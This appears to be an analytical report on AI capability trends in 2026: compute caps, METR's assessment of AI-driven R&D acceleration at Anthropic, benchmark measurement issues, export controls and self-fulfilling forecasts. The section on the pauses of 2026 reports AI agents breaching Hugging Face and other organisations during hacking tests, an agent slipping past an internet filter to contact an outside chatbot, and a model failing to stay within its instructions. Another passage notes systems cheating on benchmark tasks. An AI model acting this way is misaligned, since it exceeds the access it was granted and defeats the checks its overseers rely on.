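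If training compute normally grew 5-fold a year and methods improved 3-fold a year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years. If governments stopped the growth of training compute for two years while methods kept improving, effective compute would grow only 9-fold. But if the supply of chips still grew 25-fold during the halt, developers could use all of it when the halt ended, which would bring the total growth to 9 × 25 = 225-fold and leave no lasting delay. With the slope from the Llama and Qwen test, time horizons would grow about 2.7-fold during the halt instead of 12-fold, and then jump more than 4-fold when it ended.

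Even in this version, the jump only brings AI to where it would have been anyway, and society could use the two years of slower progress to prepare. The added risk is that the jump would be too fast for companies and governments to test each step.

The argument also assumes that methods improve as fast during the halt as before. That might be nearly true if the halt limited only training runs. If it also froze experimental compute, the second equation implies that progress would slow within months. With β = 1, for illustration, methods would improve about 3.2-fold in two years instead of 9-fold. AI researchers who could work without extra compute would make up some of the difference.

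The 25-fold increase in chips is harder to defend. It assumes two years of fivefold growth, which is the rate for the largest training runs. Part of that growth came from running them for longer, which doesn't add to the stock of chips. That stock has grown more slowly. By the end of 2025, customers had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, roughly two-thirds in that year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for two years, the total would grow about 7-fold. If spending on chips stayed at its 2025 level and only their cost-effectiveness improved, by 30% a year, the total would grow about 3-fold.

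Whether chip production would continue during a halt on training depends on why people buy chips. Customers could keep using existing models, and demand for tokens is already growing faster than supply. Chip factories and data centres also take years to build, so much of the capacity due to open during a two-year halt would already be under construction when it began. Both are reasons to expect production to continue. But companies also borrow and invest because they expect future models to earn far more than current ones. A halt that looked likely to last would weaken that expectation, and orders for new factories would probably fall first.

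The table combines these possibilities. The last column assumes that growth of 15-fold a year resumes after the jump.

| Two-year halt | Growth in effective compute during the halt | Jump afterwards | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips accumulate 5-fold a year | 9-fold | 25-fold | None |
| Chip additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 9-fold | 7-fold | 6 months |
| Chip spending stays flat | 9-fold | 3-fold | 9 months |
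| Experiments freeze and chip production stops | 3.2-fold | None | 19 months |

A developer could make the jump larger by moving chips from other uses. If training takes only a tenth of research compute, a company could increase its largest run several-fold without buying more chips, and Epoch AI expects developers to make some of this shift in the next few years even without a halt. Chips that serve customers are less available, since the company would lose revenue by moving them.

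The jump would also take time. A large training run lasts months, and developers prefer to increase scale in steps, because a method that works at one size can fail at a much larger one. A company worried about its rivals might skip some of those steps. The government could prevent that by raising the cap gradually, for example 5-fold a year, instead of removing it all at once. It would have to keep enforcing the cap for as long as companies had enough accumulated chips to exceed it.

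## Have AI capability trends changed pace, and what changed them?

No government has tried such a cap, so its effect can only be calculated. Capability trends have sped up anyway. The main indices have risen faster since 2024, and in November 2026 METR concluded that one developer, Anthropic, had roughly doubled its rate of progress without increasing its training compute any faster. The evidence that progress has sped up is fairly good, but the evidence about the causes is weaker, partly because Anthropic has kept most of it secret.

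### When the measure changes

A trend line can get steeper because systems improve faster or because researchers change the tasks, the scoring or the statistics. In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, adding tasks that take people longer and removing flawed ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the new results. On the old suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of 9 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released two years later, had one of 2 hours 53 minutes. On the new suite, the figures are 4 minutes and 3 hours 57 minutes. The revision shortened the implied doubling time between the same two models from 5.6 months to 4.1.

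In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its estimated horizons for recent systems by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals five to six weeks of progress. The uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than this correction. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives METR's interval for the same model as 5 to 66 hours and concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

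How much progress a new model appears to make also depends on the success rate used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% success, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. At 80% its horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The largest discrepancy comes from how cheating is scored, meaning cases where a system gets a task marked correct without solving it as intended. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, range from 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure to more than 270 hours if it counts as success. That is a factor of about 24, or a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

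Benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that their questions or answers got into a model's training data. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the same benchmark can overstate progress one year and understate it the next. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any single benchmark, but it can't correct a bias that most benchmarks share, such as overrepresenting tasks that a program can grade.

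### The acceleration since 2024

Even with these problems, several measures show that progress sped up around 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8. METR's January 2026 time-horizon figures depend strongly on the starting date.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
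| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

These values predate the March correction, and several later estimates are close to four months. A later starting date also leaves fewer systems to fit, so chance affects the slope more.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. The researchers fitted several curves to the history of each measure, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. This is a stricter test than looking for a bend in the data, because people who look for one in noisy data will often find it.

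Epoch AI attributes the bend in the ECI to reasoning models and their training with reinforcement learning. The timing fits only roughly, since OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the bend. The date of a bend is hard to estimate from a handful of leading models, so the gap doesn't rule out this explanation. But developers also spent more on training and let models use more compute per answer in the same period, and nobody has retrained the models of 2024 and 2025 without reinforcement learning to see what the trend would have been.

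The public ECI has kept its faster pace, which suggests that reasoning models brought a lasting change of slope. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If reasoning models had brought only a single jump, scores would have gone back to rising at the old rate.

The change may have lasted because developers kept increasing the share of compute they used for reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about 10-fold a year, compared with 3-fold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. After a developer has raised that share from, say, 5% to 50%, its compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as its total compute. By September 2026 the ECI showed no such slowdown,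 and the leading systems were too capable for METR's tasks to show one.

Reinforcement learning may also have sped up improvement on benchmarks more than improvement at useful work. It works best on problems whose answers a program can check, and most benchmarks consist of such problems.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about a change of pace inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, records of how its methods had improved, staff numbers, the volume of code its researchers produced and its spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered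 too sensitive.

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic calculates AECI from both internal and external benchmarks, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) had given a speed-up of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

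Newer models also make the result less sensitive to where the analyst places the bend. Anthropic had made a similar calculation in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold. With the bend one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3-fold, because the steeper line depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. METR had more models after the bend, and it repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Almost every version gave a figure near 2, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors).

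METR judges, partly from unpublished evidence, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic's growing compute still contributed to progress, but if that contribution stayed about the same from year to year, everything else must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Ho and colleagues' central estimate attributes about 55% of yearly progress to better methods and the rest to compute. If the same split applied to Anthropic, a 1.9-fold rise in the overall rate of progress would require better methods to arrive about 2.7 times as fast.

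This result counts against applying the compute-proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues to Anthropic in 2026, since the model predicts a change of pace only when compute growth changes. It doesn't refute the whole model, because METR's published finding concerns training compute, while in the model experimental compute improves methods.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it considers this number very uncertain. One reason for the guess is that, according to Rodriguez, extra hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Another is that progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help.

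The timing of the acceleration is weaker evidence that AI caused it than it seems. METR itself thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was also fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI. Both organisations therefore give AI the least credit for the months when the timing fits best, so the case for AI as the main cause depends mostly on what happened in 2026.

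Employees' own estimates are much higher than 2. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's productivity is different from the company's rate of progress. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the researcher finishes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast.

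People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. The AI systems of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the trial is weak evidence about current productivity, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, also considered it very unlikely that AI was then as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast.

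Code counts don't rely on self-reports, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026) argues that this means a researcher's total output has more than doubled, provided that each line is worth as much as before. Other METR researchers disagree with him. AI systems can easily write verbose code, and nobody has published a measurement of how much of the extra code was useful.

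Anthropic has also started to measure how much of its research Claude does. On its scale, AI "leads" a task when it can complete most of the work from a general instruction under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. The acceleration therefore began while Claude was leading almost none of the research. This agrees with what employees told METR, that AI had mainly helped human researchers rather than replaced them.

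If METR is right about the cause, a developer could slow its progress by restricting the use of AI in research, even if its supply of chips kept growing. A limit on training compute would largely not affect that use.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the report. METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

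### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects twice as much progress in a year as it would have made at its earlier pace, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Estimates and statements about the threshold changed repeatedly within a few months.

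| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration of less than 2-fold |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5-fold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9-fold on AECI |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model does not meet the threshold, but this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Filing for Anthropic's share offering | Threshold met, based on expected progress |

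The August statement was true only by a small margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

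In its 10 November filing, Anthropic bases the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed in current models. It doesn't identify those future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them. In an earlier version, filed on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Benchmark trends always have this delay, because the research behind a model is finished before anyone tests it. Relying on forecasts avoids the delay, but Anthropic has not published them.

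McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis. When Zinner wrote on 12 November, the company had published only the system card and the filing.

### Reasons for doubt

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez summarises, reads Anthropic's scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Such a jump raises every later score without speeding up later progress. Once Ord allows for it, the line is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. This is a fair answer, but readers have to accept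 evidence they can't see. Ord's figure is also within the range that METR said would not surprise it.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts eight months behind the leaders and catches up a year later has made 20 months of progress in 12, or 1.7 times the leaders' pace, even if the leaders have not sped up. Anthropic's acceleration does look smaller when compared with rival models than with its own past. METR suggests that the company may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

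Similarly, an industry's total growth can speed up without any company's growth speeding up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of about 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic's share of it increased.

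Public models give little support for a second acceleration after the one in 2024. The public ECI has risen at a steady 14 to 16 points a year since then. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks METR is right, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Only the unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend, so outsiders need data that the companies control to tell whether progress has sped up since 2025.

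Ramez Naam objects that benchmarks exaggerate both the level and the growth of useful ability. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about the tasks their own researchers give to AI systems. At 80% success, the systems could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for badly specified tasks. Estimates derived from the ECI and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Some gap was to be expected, because specialists can finish METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times define the tasks' length, but the gap Naam found is larger. The length of task that systems could handle at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend implies.

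These figures are good evidence that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't transfer to everyday research. They are weaker evidence against METR's assessment, because they cover different companies and the trend at OpenAI covers only a few months. Researchers may also give an AI system harder problems as it improves, and harder problems don't necessarily take a person longer. METR's index can also err in the opposite direction. Progress in its mathematics scores has hardly sped up, even though AI systems began to solve famous open problems during the same period.

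Naam also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI. If they are right, the faster trend is compatible with diminishing returns. Each gain could cost more than the last, but progress would still speed up if companies increased their spending quickly enough. The acceleration would end when spending stopped growing faster. Before it saw Anthropic's data, METR had similar reasons to expect no marked acceleration.

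The two findings conflict less than they seem to. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and AI agents. Garicano and Imas would count money spent on running Claude as a research assistant as an extra input, while METR would count it as a contribution from AI. Finding out whether AI has made research more productive would require comparing Anthropic's progress with everything it spent on research, including the agents, and the figures for that are not public.

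### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in similar tests.

| Developer | Date | Work affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
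| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Ended 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold until that date |
| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Announced by 25 September | Other training, evaluation and inference with tool use, for its most capable models | Until it has further safeguards |
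| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

Anthropic also halted its external cyber evaluations. OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions.

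None of the current indices could detect a pause of a few weeks. At 15 points a year, the ECI rises by about 0.6 points in two weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1 point above Anthropic's own trend line, equivalent to almost four weeks of progress on that line, and Anthropic considered the difference within the margin of error. Time horizons are even less precise. If they double every four months, a complete two-week stop would make the next system's horizon about 8% shorter, but the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end.

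Even a three-month halt would be hard to detect at first. It would leave ECI scores about 4 points lower than they would otherwise be, but Mythos Preview alone was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend. Researchers would need several later models to separate the effect of the halt from an unusually good or bad release.

Most of the 2026 pauses affected only part of reinforcement learning, and other research could continue. Anthropic still finished training one new model in August or September and another in September or October. An index of the frontier uses the best model from any company, so if one developer pauses, a rival's next release can still raise the index.

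Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have the opposite effect on a public index. If no rival released an equally good model, its trend line would flatten even though OpenAI had already built the system. Public trends measure what companies decide to release, and in 2026 safety concerns became one reason to hold a model back.

Internal records would be better for measuring the effect of a pause, because they include compute and test scores from between releases. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. An evaluator with that access could compare the weeks before, during and after a pause.

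### Chip export controls as a natural experiment

American export controls are a longer-lasting intervention. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. If access to compute determines the pace of progress, Chinese developers should have fallen further and further behind.

Chinese models have stayed behind American ones, but there is no clear sign that the gap keeps widening. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also finds a clear American lead. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led its index with 58 points. Xiaomi reports that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, which it says is the highest among models that anyone can download. The difference in scores can't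 be converted directly into months, and it leaves out any better models that Chinese companies haven't released.

A stable gap in months means both countries are progressing at about the same pace. If the controls had halved the pace of Chinese progress, the gap would have grown by six months a year, or 18 months in three years. The measured gaps make an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller one is harder to rule out. If Chinese progress had been 20% slower, the gap would have grown by only about seven months in three years, which is less than the difference between the smallest and largest gaps in Epoch AI's record.

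The controls also didn't completely cut off China's supply of chips. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with the first version of the rules and sold it in China until the US government tightened them in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries. The measured gap therefore reflects restrictions that were partial and changed over time.

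Chinese developers' progress also depends on factors unrelated to the controls. They can learn from American research and models, so catching up takes fewer resources than leading, which could hide the effect of having fewer chips. American companies have increased their spending on data centres enormously since 2022, so they would probably have gained a lead in compute even without the controls. A shortage of chips may also have pushed Chinese researchers to look harder for efficient methods, in which case the controls would have both reduced their compute and improved their methods.

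A cleaner test would need a group of Chinese developers with unrestricted access to chips but the same money, staff and knowledge of foreign research, and no such group exists. The stable gap is evidence that the controls did not have a very large effect on the pace of Chinese progress, but the gap would look much the same if they had done nothing or if the lower cost of catching up had offset a moderate slowdown.

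## Can a forecast bring about what it predicts?

American spending on data centres depends partly on forecasts. Companies order chips and build power plants years in advance because they expect larger models to be worth the cost. If the spending then produces better models, the forecast has helped to cause the progress it predicted. Chip makers helped Moore's law hold for decades by planning around it. It is harder to tell whether forecasts have the same effect on AI scaling, because investors in AI also react to sales and to rivals.

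### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast an economy, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did and therefore the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work on the problem, gives two examples. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to that road and fill it, so the forecast is self-defeating.

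In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still be correct if the forecaster accounts for how people will react to it. They showed that at least one such forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

Suppose that an industry would grow 2% a year if nobody believed in growth. Each percentage point of expected growth leads companies to build enough factories to add half a point. With f for the forecast and y for the outcome,

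y = 2 + 0.5 × f

A forecaster who ignores the reaction and predicts 2% will see growth of 3%. A revised forecast of 3% brings growth of 3.5%, and further revisions approach 4%. Only a forecast of 4% proves correct, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If nobody had expected growth, the industry would have grown by only 2%.

With a negative coefficient, a warning weakens its own prediction. Suppose that 6 serious accidents a year would happen if nobody expected any, and that each predicted accident prompts enough precautions to prevent half an accident:

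y = 6 − 0.5 × f

If a warning of 6 accidents is followed by only 3, critics may call it exaggerated, even though the other 3 were prevented because people believed the warning. The forecast that would prove correct is again 4.

| How the outcome responds | Forecast of 0 | Forecast of 4 | Forecast of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling (2 + 0.5f) | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| No response (always 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
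| Self-defeating (6 − 0.5f) | 6 | 4 | 3.5 |

Someone who sees only a forecast of 4 and an outcome of 4 can't tell these cases apart. Their outcomes differ only when people believe some other forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the same point more generally by constructing predictors that shape events and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

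The strength of the response matters too. If each point of expected growth added 1.5 points instead of half a point, a forecast of 2% would bring growth of 5%, a forecast of 5% would bring 9.5%, and the forecasts would keep rising until something else, such as a shortage of money, stopped them. In some cases, more than one forecast could prove correct. If companies build new factories only when they expect growth above 3%, the industry might grow 2% without the factories and 6% with them. A forecast of either 2% or 6% would then come true if people believed it.

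*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea into machine learning. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually deal with such effects by retraining the model on new data. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. The paper proves that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

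A stable forecast does not always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heads is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point added to the forecast. A forecast of 62.5% is then exactly right. A forecast of 66.7% is too high, since the true chance becomes 63.3%, but its average squared error is slightly smaller because the coin has become more predictable. A forecaster judged by average squared error would therefore do better by exaggerating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, to distinguish it from learning to predict the world as it is.

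### Moore's law as an industry target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten more years, which implied a thousandfold increase. He had only four data points, according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every year until 1980 and every two years after that. Engineers later restated the law in terms of transistors, and then transistors per dollar. These revisions make the law look more accurate than the original forecast was.

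Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who named Moore's law, also did much to spread it. He calculated that transistors would work better as they shrank, when most people assumed the opposite, and he took Moore's latest charts to companies, universities and the military. Kevin Kelly's essay in The Technium, *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, quotes Mead as saying the law is "really about people's belief system". In Mead's view, people put effort only into what they believe is possible.

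Chip makers also had a practical reason to share a target. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different companies supply the tools and materials. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that these companies have to plan each change long before the chips that need it exist, without knowing exactly what the others are doing. Moore's law gave them a common target, and in the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association turned it into a published roadmap. Raj Gupta, who ran the materials supplier Rohm and Haas, said the roadmap specified what performance the industry needed from new materials and by when.

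Each chip company kept to the schedule set by Moore's law partly because it expected the others to. Gordon Moore said in 1996 that the law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

Companies could also change the target. Moore recalled that once companies realised they were introducing a new manufacturing process every three years, they started aiming for every two, to get ahead of competitors. "We changed the slope," he said. Similarly, IBM had increased the storage density of its hard disks by about 25% a year since 1956, but smaller competitors began to improve faster, and in 1990 it set a target of 60% a year. By the late 1990s the rate exceeded 100%. IBM and its competitors also spent more on research in those years, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the target.

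### The case that chips would have improved anyway

Walden Rhines, a former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, attributes the steady progress to the learning curve, another name for the experience curve. He plotted the cost of a switch against the total number ever made, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and got a straight line on logarithmic axes. As Bits&Chips describes his view, Soviet engineers completely cut off from the West would also have reduced costs exponentially.

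As evidence, Kelly points out that magnetic storage began improving exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil traced a similar rise in calculations per dollar back to about 1900. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published his curves for the cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for such a trend. People can't have been working towards a target they hadn't heard of, so exponential improvement doesn't require a shared forecast.

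Kelly also asks why belief had not done the same for solar panels. This argument is weaker, because their price fell by about 11% a year on average in the data that Lafond and colleagues later studied. Kelly accepts that money and regulation can change a trend's pace, though he thinks its direction is inevitable.

The forecast could also affect costs under Rhines's curve. If cumulative production lowers costs, which the statistical comparison with Moore's law did not settle, companies that build factories earlier because of a target would bring the savings forward.

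But belief in Moore's law couldn't remove the physical limits. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that, depending on the measure of performance, the law has either stalled already or will soon meet fundamental limits. Experts had announced its end too early several times, including IBM scientists who gave it another ten years in 1978 and again in 1988. Other trends in the industry ended much sooner. In 1975 Moore extrapolated the growth of silicon wafers to show how ridiculous extrapolation could be, and got a diameter of nearly two metres by 2000, whereas manufacturers reached 30 centimetres.

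### From scaling laws to data centres

Investors' beliefs can't change a scaling law, but they can change how much compute and data developers use, and therefore the capability trend. In an equation like the one for industrial growth, the coefficient of 0.5 would combine how much a forecast of faster progress speeds up compute growth with how much that speeds up capability growth. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the effect of compute on capabilities is close to one for one. Nobody has measured how strongly compute responds to forecasts.

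The sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguishes between a model that people merely use, one that changes their behaviour, and one that makes the world resemble it. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), the standard example of the third and strongest effect is the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which became true by influencing traders.

There is good evidence that people use scaling laws to make decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the laws' consistency has led many developers and investors to use them to inform major investment decisions. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have converged on a growth strategy guided by scaling laws. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, was more cautious in late 2024. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2025),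 he compared scaling laws to Moore's law, called both empirical observations rather than physical laws, and welcomed some scepticism.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) gives longer-term figures for these four companies and Oracle, from a paper by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh. The cash flows in the table follow from the surpluses and shortfall he reports.

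| Year | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Spending as a share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | $252 billion | 38% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $603 billion | 69% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $801 billion | $708 billion | 113% |

When the companies could pay for data centres out of their own earnings, it was mainly their executives who had to believe in future progress. Now that spending exceeds cash flow, lenders and outside investors have to believe in it too.

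AI developers have promised to pay for much of the new capacity. Anthropic's IPO prospectus lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half is due by 2030. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that agreements with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. That is about $37 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which would mean investors are being asked to pay for a forecast about capabilities.

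These contracts partly serve the purpose of the chip roadmap by specifying how much capacity suppliers must deliver and when. But each covers only the companies that signed it, and no industry body sets a common schedule. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) notes that AI has no single agreed pace for efficiency improvements and no law as crisp as Moore's.

New data centres make larger training runs possible, but training uses only part of their capacity. In *数万亿美元AI投资押注了什么？*, 李 summarises an argument by the Bloomberg strategist Simon White, who estimates that training accounts for 20–40% of token use. White thinks training would be the first use of compute to suffer if scaling laws stopped holding.

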